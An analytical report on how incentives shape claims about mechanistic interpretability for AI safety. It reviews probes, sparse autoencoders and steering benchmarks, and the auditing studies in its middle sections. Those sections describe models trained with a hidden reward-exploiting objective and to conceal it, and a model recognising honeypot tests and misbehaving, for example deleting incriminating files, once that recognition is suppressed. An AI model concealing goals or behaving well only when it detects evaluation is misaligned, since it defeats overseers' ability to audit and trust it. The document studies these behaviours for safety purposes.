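# How institutional incentives shape claims about mechanistic interpretability's usefulness for AI safety

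## What interpretability is claimed to do for safety, and when a claim is inflated

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a model does by the computations inside it. A language model such as Claude or Gemini consists of billions of numbers set by training, and an engineer can read all of them without learning why the model gave a particular answer. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes the field by its ambition to reverse-engineer a network completely, perhaps down to something like pseudocode, and by its "strong motivation towards AI safety". Much of the field's support rests on the expectation that people who understand models will be able to make them safer. Most of the people who make and judge this claim work for institutions that gain from a higher or lower estimate of how useful interpretability is for safety.

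*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from most of the kinds of institution that do the research: AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind), independent research organisations (Apollo Research, FAR AI, EleutherAI), universities (MIT, Harvard, Northeastern) and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. Other groups also have a stake in the research: the funders and investors who pay for it, the journals and conferences that publish it, the governments that may come to rely on it, and other safety research programmes that compete for the same people and money.

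### Features, probes and steering

A model's internals are its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which it computes anew for each input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for a concept. Single neurons seldom represent one concept each, because a model encodes more concepts than it has neurons and most neurons respond to a mix of them. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

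A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. To build one for refusal, they collect prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, record the activations for each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already produces. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

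Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. In Anthropic's best-known example, Golden Gate Claude, researchers amplified the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Whether an interpretability method is worth using depends on the baseline, the simpler method it must beat. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if those fail. The appropriate baseline varies with the method being tested. A probe is a baseline for an SAE, and a fair baseline for a probe might be a second language model that reads the transcript.

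### What the methods are supposed to do for safety

In AI safety, a theory of impact is a researcher's account of how their work would reduce risk from AI. Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected nineteen such theories in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), and most fall under one of four uses.

Internals seem to matter most for finding hidden goals or deception, because the model's answers are what is in doubt. Amodei compares relying on those answers to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Nanda argued in 2022 that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so its internals might reveal deception even if its outputs hide it perfectly. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would not know how to think deceptive thoughts undetected. A commenter replied that five-year-olds would be a better analogy, since the model would be cleverer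 than the people inspecting it. In a companion post on research directions, Nanda's current team at Google DeepMind proposes the more modest task of establishing whether a model that took a single harmful action was scheming or merely confused.

Auditing a model before release is the more ambitious use. Amodei wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weak defences against misuse. He adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model against the scan's results, because doing so would destroy the scan's value as an independent check. Auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated entries when a small discussion group rated Nanda's list. The sharpest objection came from a commenter on the list, who argued that a model that passes would have been fine without the audit, while a model that fails is held back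 and somebody less careful builds the same thing. The commenter later granted that this understated the value of auditing, since rivals who know that a developer audits deeply may feel less need to race.

Interpretability might also help fix faults in models or in the tests run on them. Some safety tests go wrong because the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Steering can suppress that recognition, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic work in which simple steering did this better than more complex methods. Developers could also intervene during training, for instance by removing an unwanted concept from the model's activations. Google DeepMind likes the idea but warns that enough training pressure breaks every such intervention, and that "just get better data" is an extremely strong baseline.

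The vaguest use is understanding models in general, which was also the most popular use in that discussion group. The group's top entry was "force-multiplier on alignment research", meaning that people who can see why a model went wrong should make faster progress on everything else. Another entry was that the field may not need a theory of impact, because understanding an opaque system is almost certain to help. One commenter thought it could do harm by speeding up the development of more capable models. A claim this broad is hard to check because nobody has said what result would count against it. Google DeepMind's remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal.

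### Four levels of claim

All four uses allow modest and immodest claims, and the same piece of research can prompt either. Take an invented probe that researchers built to detect lies. Sentences about it could stand at four levels:

| Claim level | Sample sentence (invented) | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | "A probe can tell the model's lies from its honest answers in our data." | Accuracy on examples that the researchers kept out of training |
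| Demonstration | "We trained a model to lie about its instructions, and the probe exposed it." | A success on a safety-relevant case, possibly an artificial one |
| Advantage over baselines | "The probe catches more lies than a second model reading the transcript, at the same cost." | A fair contest on a safety task, with real effort put into the simpler method |
| Assurance | "The probe found no deception, so the company can release the model." | A known rate of misses under the conditions of real use, low enough to bear the decision |

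A claim is inflated when its level is higher than the evidence supports, and deflated when its level is lower. If the probe's builders have only the evidence in the first row but publish the sentence in the last, they have inflated their result. If they have won the contest in the third row and a critic calls the probe purely of academic interest, the critic has deflated the result. A very large claim is neither inflated nor deflated if the evidence supports it.

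More evidence of the same kind does not justify a claim higher in the table. Even if a probe caught all of a thousand planted lies, that result would not show how many of them a second model would have caught, or whether lies that a model learned on its own resemble planted ones.

A goal becomes an inflated claim when someone repeats it as a description of tools that exist. Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would be assurance or close to it. This isn't inflated as a target, though readers can fairly ask how likely the company is to meet it. In the essay that states the goal, Amodei concedes that there is still "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Google DeepMind's team has a more modest aim. It considers interpretability weak at being "complete or precise" and picks uses that don't require high confidence in an explanation.

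Inflation also happens within the lowest level, when evidence for one scientific statement is used to support a stronger one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence they require: observing the model, intervening on it, or knowing what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In its running example, refusal, a successful probe shows that one can read refusal off the activations at some layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. Successful steering shows that a change at that layer alters refusal under the tested conditions, but leaves open whether this is *the* refusal mechanism or whether the effect holds under a new jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a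 model out of its safeguards).

They then compared wording with method in 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. The figure fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may only be convention, such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Such wording was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), whereas one would expect more of it in abstracts if authors were exaggerating in the part that most people read. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of a habit across the field, which seems right, although incentives could still be behind that habit.

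Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a section stating the conditions under which an experiment would show a cause and not just a correlate. They found none in ten papers, which they had picked deliberately and which one person coded. They also found none in a larger set of thirty, but that result is weaker than it sounds because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and so could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu state this limit a few pages after the figure that gives the headline number.

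### Three complaints that people run together

Critics of interpretability often combine three charges: that claims about it are overstated, that it takes too large a share of safety effort, and that the people promoting it are insincere. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

To show that a claim is overstated, a critic has to compare its wording with the evidence and find that the claim is at a higher level than the evidence supports. This doesn't require judging anyone's motives. Joshi and colleagues state that their percentages measure how a reader might interpret the wording, not what the writers intended or whether the findings are wrong.

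Whether interpretability receives too much effort depends on what another researcher or another million dollars would achieve there compared with elsewhere. The accuracy of the field's papers doesn't answer that question. A field whose papers constantly exaggerate could still deserve more people if the alternatives were worse, and a field could be overcrowded even if every paper were worded perfectly.

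Insincerity is the hardest to establish because it concerns what a speaker believed at the time. Evidence could include internal documents that contradict the public statement, different stories for different audiences, or a claim that someone keeps repeating after accepting a correction. A financial interest is not evidence of insincerity, because many people sincerely believe what it suits them to believe. The accusation of safety-washing, that companies present work as safety work mainly to gain trust, usually combines the complaints of insincerity and overstatement, and it needs evidence for both.

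### How much an interested party's announcement should count

An incentive to make a claim does not make the claim false. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, but that motive has no bearing on whether its tools work. It does make people more likely to hear good news even if the tools don't work, so good news should persuade them less.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that 30% of tools of a certain kind work. A company announces success 90% of the time when its tool works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because it tries several tests and publishes the flattering one. Out of 100 such tools, 30 work and the company announces 27 of them. Of the 70 that fail, it announces 42. Someone who reads an announcement is therefore looking at one of 69, of which 27 are true:

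$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{announced}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%$$

If an independent tester examines the same tools and reports success for 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't, it makes 27 true reports and 7 false ones. A report of success then raises belief that a tool works from 30% to 27/34, or about 79%. The tester is no better than the company at recognising a tool that works, so its reports are stronger evidence only because it makes fewer false ones. The tester is nine times as likely to report success when a tool works as when it fails, compared with 1.5 times for the company.

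So the company's announcement is still weak evidence that its tool works, and ignoring it would also be a mistake. It would be worthless only if the company announced failures as readily as successes. The company's silence is stronger evidence. Only 3 working tools go unannounced, compared with 28 failures, so if a company says nothing about its tool, a reader's belief that it works should fall to about 10%.

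A report of failure is also weaker evidence when it comes from people who gain from bad news. Suppose a rival research programme reports failure 90% of the time when the tool fails and 60% of the time when the tool works. Its report of failure should lower belief that the tool works only from 30% to about 22%.

Nobody knows the real rates for any company or critic, and they surely differ between claims. But fixing the test before seeing the results, publishing failed attempts, and giving outsiders enough access to repeat the work all plainly reduce false reports. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for labs to publish their claims in a common machine-readable form, so that others can recompute the scores. Once outsiders can do that, they can judge the result itself and rely much less on who announced it.

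## What interpretability has contributed to safety work so far

Until 2025 hardly anyone had tested whether interpretability helps people do a practical task better than simpler methods would. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which sparse autoencoders had helped and listed three. Each was a close study of a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied. They knew of only two published failures. There is more evidence now, and it is mixed. Interpretability has helped researchers notice things about a model that they did not know to look for, but simple methods have usually done as well or better on tasks defined in advance.

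### A planted objective and four teams of auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of auditing. Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators gave a language model a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it. The objective was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training.

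To plant this aim, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in such graders. One was that graders like recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit only some of the flaws. It also exploited the others, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to admit to the aim.

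Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer can, and did not find it.

It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to this success, because the winners had both SAEs and access to the training data. SAEs let auditors look for features that were active when the model behaved oddly, then retrieve the training documents that activated the same features. But the training data included the documents used to plant the objective. In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which retrieves documents by their meaning and needs no access to the model's internals, was a good baseline for the SAE method.

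The sample of four teams is also very small. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. Two more teams would have made the result more informative, one with the training data but not the model's internals, and one with the reverse. An auditor of a real model may well be in the second team's position, because there may be no documents describing a goal that the model developed by accident.

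So the game counts as a demonstration. It was a good one because the auditors did not know the answer and could have failed, as one team did.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Later in 2025 Anthropic used similar tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it was about to release, where nobody knew the answer. One of Anthropic's tests for misalignment consists of 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model can do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting files that incriminate it, and apparently get away with it. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved about 11% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But in more than 80% of cases Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (a developer's published report on the testing of a model it releases).

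A perfect score is weaker evidence when the model detects that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model externally, also could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the model's low deception rate. The sample of 100 prompts is also small. A model that misbehaves on 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$.

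Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to stop the model from recognizing that it was being tested. They first looked for SAE features that were more active on misalignment tests in the final model than in an early snapshot. Four stood out, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". They found six more less systematically, including one labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

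They also built four directions without an SAE, from pairs of contrasting sentences. For one of these they recorded the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and at the end of "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second from the first. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction at every token (a word or part of a word) while the model worked through a honeypot:

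$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation, $h'$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the alteration. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ by hand.

Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most of the others. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. Mentions of tests fell less and misbehaviour stayed at zero, so damage to the model alone does not explain the effect.

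Anthropic claimed less than the common retelling, in which interpretability uncovered the model's true rate of misalignment, 8%, and the details support the smaller claim. The 8–9% figure is the highest result among fourteen directions on one test. On a second test, about research sabotage, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases out of 50. On a third, about financial crime, it stayed at zero. The researchers could not rule out that their directions captured some ethics along with test awareness, in which case subtracting them would make the model less ethical as well as less suspicious. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about it, and the researchers thought steering might simply have impaired its reasoning.

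The researchers also tested the features without steering. Among answers in which an earlier snapshot of the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The result could also occur without scheming, since recognising a test might just remind a model of its principles.

The audit showed that the model's clean score depended partly on its recognising the test. Reading the answers alone would have given grounds for suspicion, but it could not have shown what happens when that recognition weakens. The audit also gave Anthropic some reassurance, because the final model's misbehaviour under steering never exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. A year earlier, the field could not have offered such a demonstration on a commercial model just before release. The audit did not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, and Anthropic concluded that it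 needed more realistic tests.

The system card's results are less clear-cut than Nanda's verdict that simple steering did better here than more complex methods. In a second set of experiments, in which another model acted as an auditor over many turns, one of the two directions that stood out came from an SAE feature and the other from a contrast pair. The researchers also scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so the experiments weren't a strict comparison. But merely matching contrast pairs is a disappointing result for SAEs, which take far more work to build than a pair of sentences takes to write.

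A plausible reason the SAE features had no advantage is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, which was enough to write a pair of sentences that differed in it. The SAE was limited to the features it had learned, and the closest ones were about fiction, fakery and dreams. It was more useful earlier, when the researchers used it to find what had changed during training.

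### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had by then tested SAEs more deliberately. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, which developers care about and where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it may pick up chance patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for some recognisable concept, should be less prone to this and work better on new data.

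The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts run through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. To make the task hard, they wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks and put harmful-looking text into innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe restricted to one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and also did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, where it should have done especially well. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

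An SAE compresses an activation into features and then rebuilds it imperfectly. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt activations, it also did worse on the new prompts. The SAE therefore seems to have lost information that the task needed.

SAEs did help the team discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team then cleaned up the data, which may have helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The results contributed to the team's decision to put less effort into SAEs.

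Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve on standard methods across 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising whether one sentence implies another. They chose conditions in which probes struggle: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For the conditions with few examples or uneven classes, they compared a practitioner who has five standard methods with one who also has SAE probes. Each picks the method that does best on validation data before seeing the test results. This prevents the familiar mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the best one, and crediting SAEs for a lucky result.

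Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options didn't help. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, the practitioner chose one for up to 40 datasets, again without an average gain. For wrong labels and unfamiliar data, where validation scores would mislead, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and the SAE probe had no advantage. They also found that simple baselines could expose faulty datasets about as well as SAEs, which weakens the one positive result from Google DeepMind.

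*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the SAE probing results as substantially more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. This change is worth remembering when reading other early results on SAEs.

This study is not fully independent of the first. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, are on Google DeepMind's team. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, come mostly from Stanford and tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from the labels of a public set of SAEs, which ought to have suited SAEs, and tried each method on two sizes of Gemma 2. For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction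 and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero grade scores zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge if the answer no longer makes sense.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
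| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a cheap form of extra training) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was easily the best method for steering. Almost every method that intervenes on activations did badly, including SAEs. The linear probe, which was excellent at detection, was worse at steering than the SAEs. The best of the activation methods, at 0.543, was a new one that Wu and colleagues had designed themselves, so they had a stake in how it compared with the older ones.

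Detection went much better for methods that use internals, and this may be the more important result for safety. The prompting baseline is a language model that reads the text and rates whether the concept is present. A lie-detecting probe would have to beat a similar baseline, a second model that reads the transcript. Two very simple methods that use activations beat the prompting baseline by about 0.01. The task can't have been very hard, since a method that only counts words scored 0.914, but the probe also takes much less compute to run.

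Defenders of SAEs reasonably object to the labels, which a language model writes automatically and which tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the poor results. In their study, choosing features with labelled examples was enough to fix detection but not steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used their own supervised procedure to choose and label features, and SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark.

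This is a correction, since many of the useful features were there and the earlier method had failed to find them. But it doesn't reverse the result, because LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original study. A procedure that needs labelled examples also gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they find concepts nobody has labelled. Wu and colleagues' supervised methods needed 144 examples per concept, at a cost of less than a cent.

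None of these comparisons tested SAEs on what they seem to do best, which is noticing something unexpected. Benchmarks for this are hard to build because the builder has to know what the unexpected thing is. A hidden-objective game avoids this problem by not telling the auditors the objective, but such games take a lot of resources and there are few of them. So there is strong evidence against using SAEs to find known targets, but fairly little against using them to find unknown ones.

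### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic kept using SAEs for that kind of open-ended search. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic researchers trained one on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, and traced which features most influenced the model's behavior. Features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels can help an investigator decide where to look, but a label alone can't establish that a model is manipulating anybody, because the feature may also be active when the model merely reads or thinks about manipulation.

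Steering against test awareness also became part of the audit for later models. According to a second-hand account by allthings.how, a technology site, suppressing this awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic disclosed this, said it had not fully resolved the matter, and released the model.

That decision may have been right, because a larger increase under an artificial intervention, with all the uncertainties of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, does not prove that the model is dangerous. Interpretability supplied one more piece of evidence for people to weigh. To use a method as a release gate, the company would need to know its miss rate, as assurance requires, and decide in advance which result would stop a release.

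The safety verdicts published with recent models are claims of assurance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying properties. An argument of this form could rest on behavioural tests alone. Interpretability is one of several methods that can support it, by checking whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

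Outsiders also have trouble telling what evidence separates one grade of risk from the next. In the card for Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, the summary had "low" where the body had "very low", until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary. The correction was clerical, but a reader with only the evidence could hardly have told which word was wrong.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, published on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, makes a related complaint about an intermediate model. It praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and in the critic's view Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. Most of the evaluators are also models from the same family, so their agreement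 may reflect shared assumptions. Interpretability could help with the first two problems, but it helps less with the third if another Claude model writes the labels and grades the transcripts.

### Reading activations as words

The most striking interpretability result of 2026 so far concerns thoughts that a model could report but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for activations that make the model likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in an activation alters the scores that the model gives to possible output words, averaged over many contexts. Roughly:

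$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\left[\frac{\partial\,(\text{output scores})}{\partial\, h_\ell}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The averaging matters because almost any activation might affect a given word in some odd context. What survives the average is a general readiness to say the word. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space.

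The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, yet Claude seems to depend on it for deliberate reasoning. When researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in its J-space, though it wrote neither. When they gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish as fluently as before. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space altogether, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

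The J-space is interesting for safety when it contains something the model's answer leaves out. When the model received fabricated search results, words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection" appeared in the J-space even if the answer did not mention them. In models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, they could find signs of deceptive intent there on prompts that gave no outward hint of it. This is a demonstration with the same limits as the auditing game, because the researchers had planted the deception. To use the method as a deception detector, a developer would still need to know how often it raises false alarms on honest models and whether it outperforms a linear probe.

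Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model by reshaping the contents of its J-space, and report that its alignment improved. Amodei's warning about training against a brain scan applies here, because after such training a clean J-space would be weaker evidence that the model is honest.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written with colleagues, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They are well qualified to judge it, but they also gain from its success because they developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. They objected that nobody had shown information entering the J-space in the all-or-nothing way their theory predicts, and the researchers added analyses in response. Their commentary is mostly about consciousness,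 though, and a system can have a workspace like the brain's without being any easier to make safe.

In a section of the same collection, Nanda, who works for a competitor, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, another outsider reproduced a small example, also on an open model. The method therefore works at least partly for outside researchers, while most results about Claude lack this kind of independent confirmation.

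The Jacobian lens produces single words, which a person then has to interpret. Other methods have a language model explain another model's activations in full sentences. These explanations are much easier to read, but they can also mislead readers much more easily. A language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, and readers have no obvious way to tell which parts are based on the activations and which are guesses based on the topic of the conversation.

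Models already make up explanations of themselves. Dehaene and colleagues point to earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. The natural baseline for a written explanation is therefore a second model that sees only the conversation. If that model gives the same explanation, the activations have contributed nothing. An explanation deserves more trust when it correctly predicts something the second model could not have predicted, such as the content of a planted secret or the effect of steering.

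### Which results outsiders can check

The failures are easier to check than the successes. Kantamneni et al. and Wu et al. both used open models and public SAEs and released their code, which allowed Jørgensen and Hansen to re-examine AxBench and dispute part of it. Google DeepMind's experiment also used an open model, though some of its test data is internal. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Sonnet 4.5 audit or the later ones, because they depend on weights, training snapshots and SAEs that the company has not released.

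The successes may still be real despite this imbalance. The Sonnet 4.5 card includes a control, weak results and rival explanations, details that a company interested only in a good story would leave out. It is also unclear how far the failures generalise. The open models in these comparisons have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and SAEs might do better on a larger model with better labels. Most of the people who could test that work at the companies.

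| Case | Claim level reached | Baseline or control | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game (Marks and colleagues) | Demonstration, with a planted objective | A team without weights or training data; semantic search was a good baseline in the follow-up | Teams that did not know the objective, in a game run by Anthropic and collaborators |
| Sonnet 4.5 audit (Anthropic) | Demonstration on a model about to be released | Random features and earlier models, as controls | Anthropic only |
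| Linear probe for harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | Advantage over SAE probes on new jailbreaks | SAE probes | Google DeepMind, on an open model with some internal data |
| SAE probes on 113 datasets (Kantamneni and colleagues) | No advantage over baselines | Five standard probing methods | A group including two Google DeepMind researchers; public code |
| SAE steering (Wu and colleagues) | No advantage over baselines | Prompting, fine-tuning, difference in means | Mostly Stanford researchers; public code; Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of it |
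| J-space (Gurnee and colleagues) | Scientific finding; demonstration with planted deception | The same model with its J-space left alone, as a control | Outsiders replicated parts on open models; Anthropic only for Claude |
| Test-awareness steering on Opus 4.7 (allthings.how) | Demonstration that Anthropic weighed in a release decision | Earlier models | Anthropic only |

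## How AI companies present their interpretability results

Most people who hear about an interpretability result never read the paper. They read the company's post, a news story based on the post, or a policy document written from an imperfect memory of the news story. The writers of these accounts have different audiences to please and can easily cut the caveats. Anthropic's SAE papers of October 2023 and May 2024, both of which the company promoted, are a good case to trace. Between the two, an investment firm told the White House that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem.

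### What the two papers showed

The October 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a language model with a single layer. It used an SAE to look for monosemantic features, which each stand for only one concept, and found features for such things as uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations. This was a scientific finding about a model too small to be useful, and the title, beginning with "Towards", did not overstate it. The researchers later recalled that a major concern at the time was whether the method would work on large models. If it didn't, it could do little for safety.

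*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find interpretable features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the model's middle layer. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others related to possible harms, such as security holes in code, flattery, biological weapons and deception. When the researchers amplified such a feature, Claude's behaviour changed to match. With the feature for unsafe code set to five times its highest observed value, Claude introduced a buffer overflow into a program that the unmodified model had written correctly.

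The paper's list of key results opens with "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." The evidence supports a narrow reading of this, that SAEs found some interpretable features in one layer of one large model. A hurried reader will take it as the much stronger claim that SAEs make large models interpretable. The researchers said they chose their first examples for being easy to interpret. Their SAEs left up to about a third of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. So most of the 30 million features that Amodei counts in this model are dead. About 12 million (35% of 33.6 million) were alive, though some of the dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

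It is also hard to say whether an SAE is any good. Training adjusts it to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether people can understand the features or whether the features explain what Claude does, which is what the researchers care about. The paper's scaling laws predict only that more computing power will lower the loss. Templeton and colleagues found the loss a useful proxy but had no gold standard to check it against. Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", they conceded that it was unclear whether such results get at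 "the fundamental thing we care about".

The closest thing to a safety application was a small case study of deception. The researchers told Claude to "forget" a word, which it cannot do, and Claude said it had. They looked at which features were active just before the answer, found one for internal conflict, and amplified it to twice its maximum activation. Claude then revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This is a demonstration on a prompt the researchers picked because it reliably produced a false answer. They did not compare the method with a baseline, such as asking for honesty in the prompt.

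"Scaling Monosemanticity" states plainly that it "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. But this statement comes almost forty pages into the PDF and is missing from the list of key results, although the introduction does warn that a model can know about lies without telling any. The web version of May 2024 had no abstract and opened with the earlier success on a one-layer model. The PDF, which dates from 2026, has an abstract in which the researchers admit that they "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. That admission would have been more useful in 2024, when the press was reading the paper.

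### The company's post

Anthropic announced the May 2024 result in a post called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which begins by reporting "a significant advance" and describes the work as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". The claim to be first may well be true, but outsiders could hardly check it because companies keep the internals of their commercial models private. Being first mattered a good deal to Anthropic's reputation, but it has little bearing on whether the work is useful.

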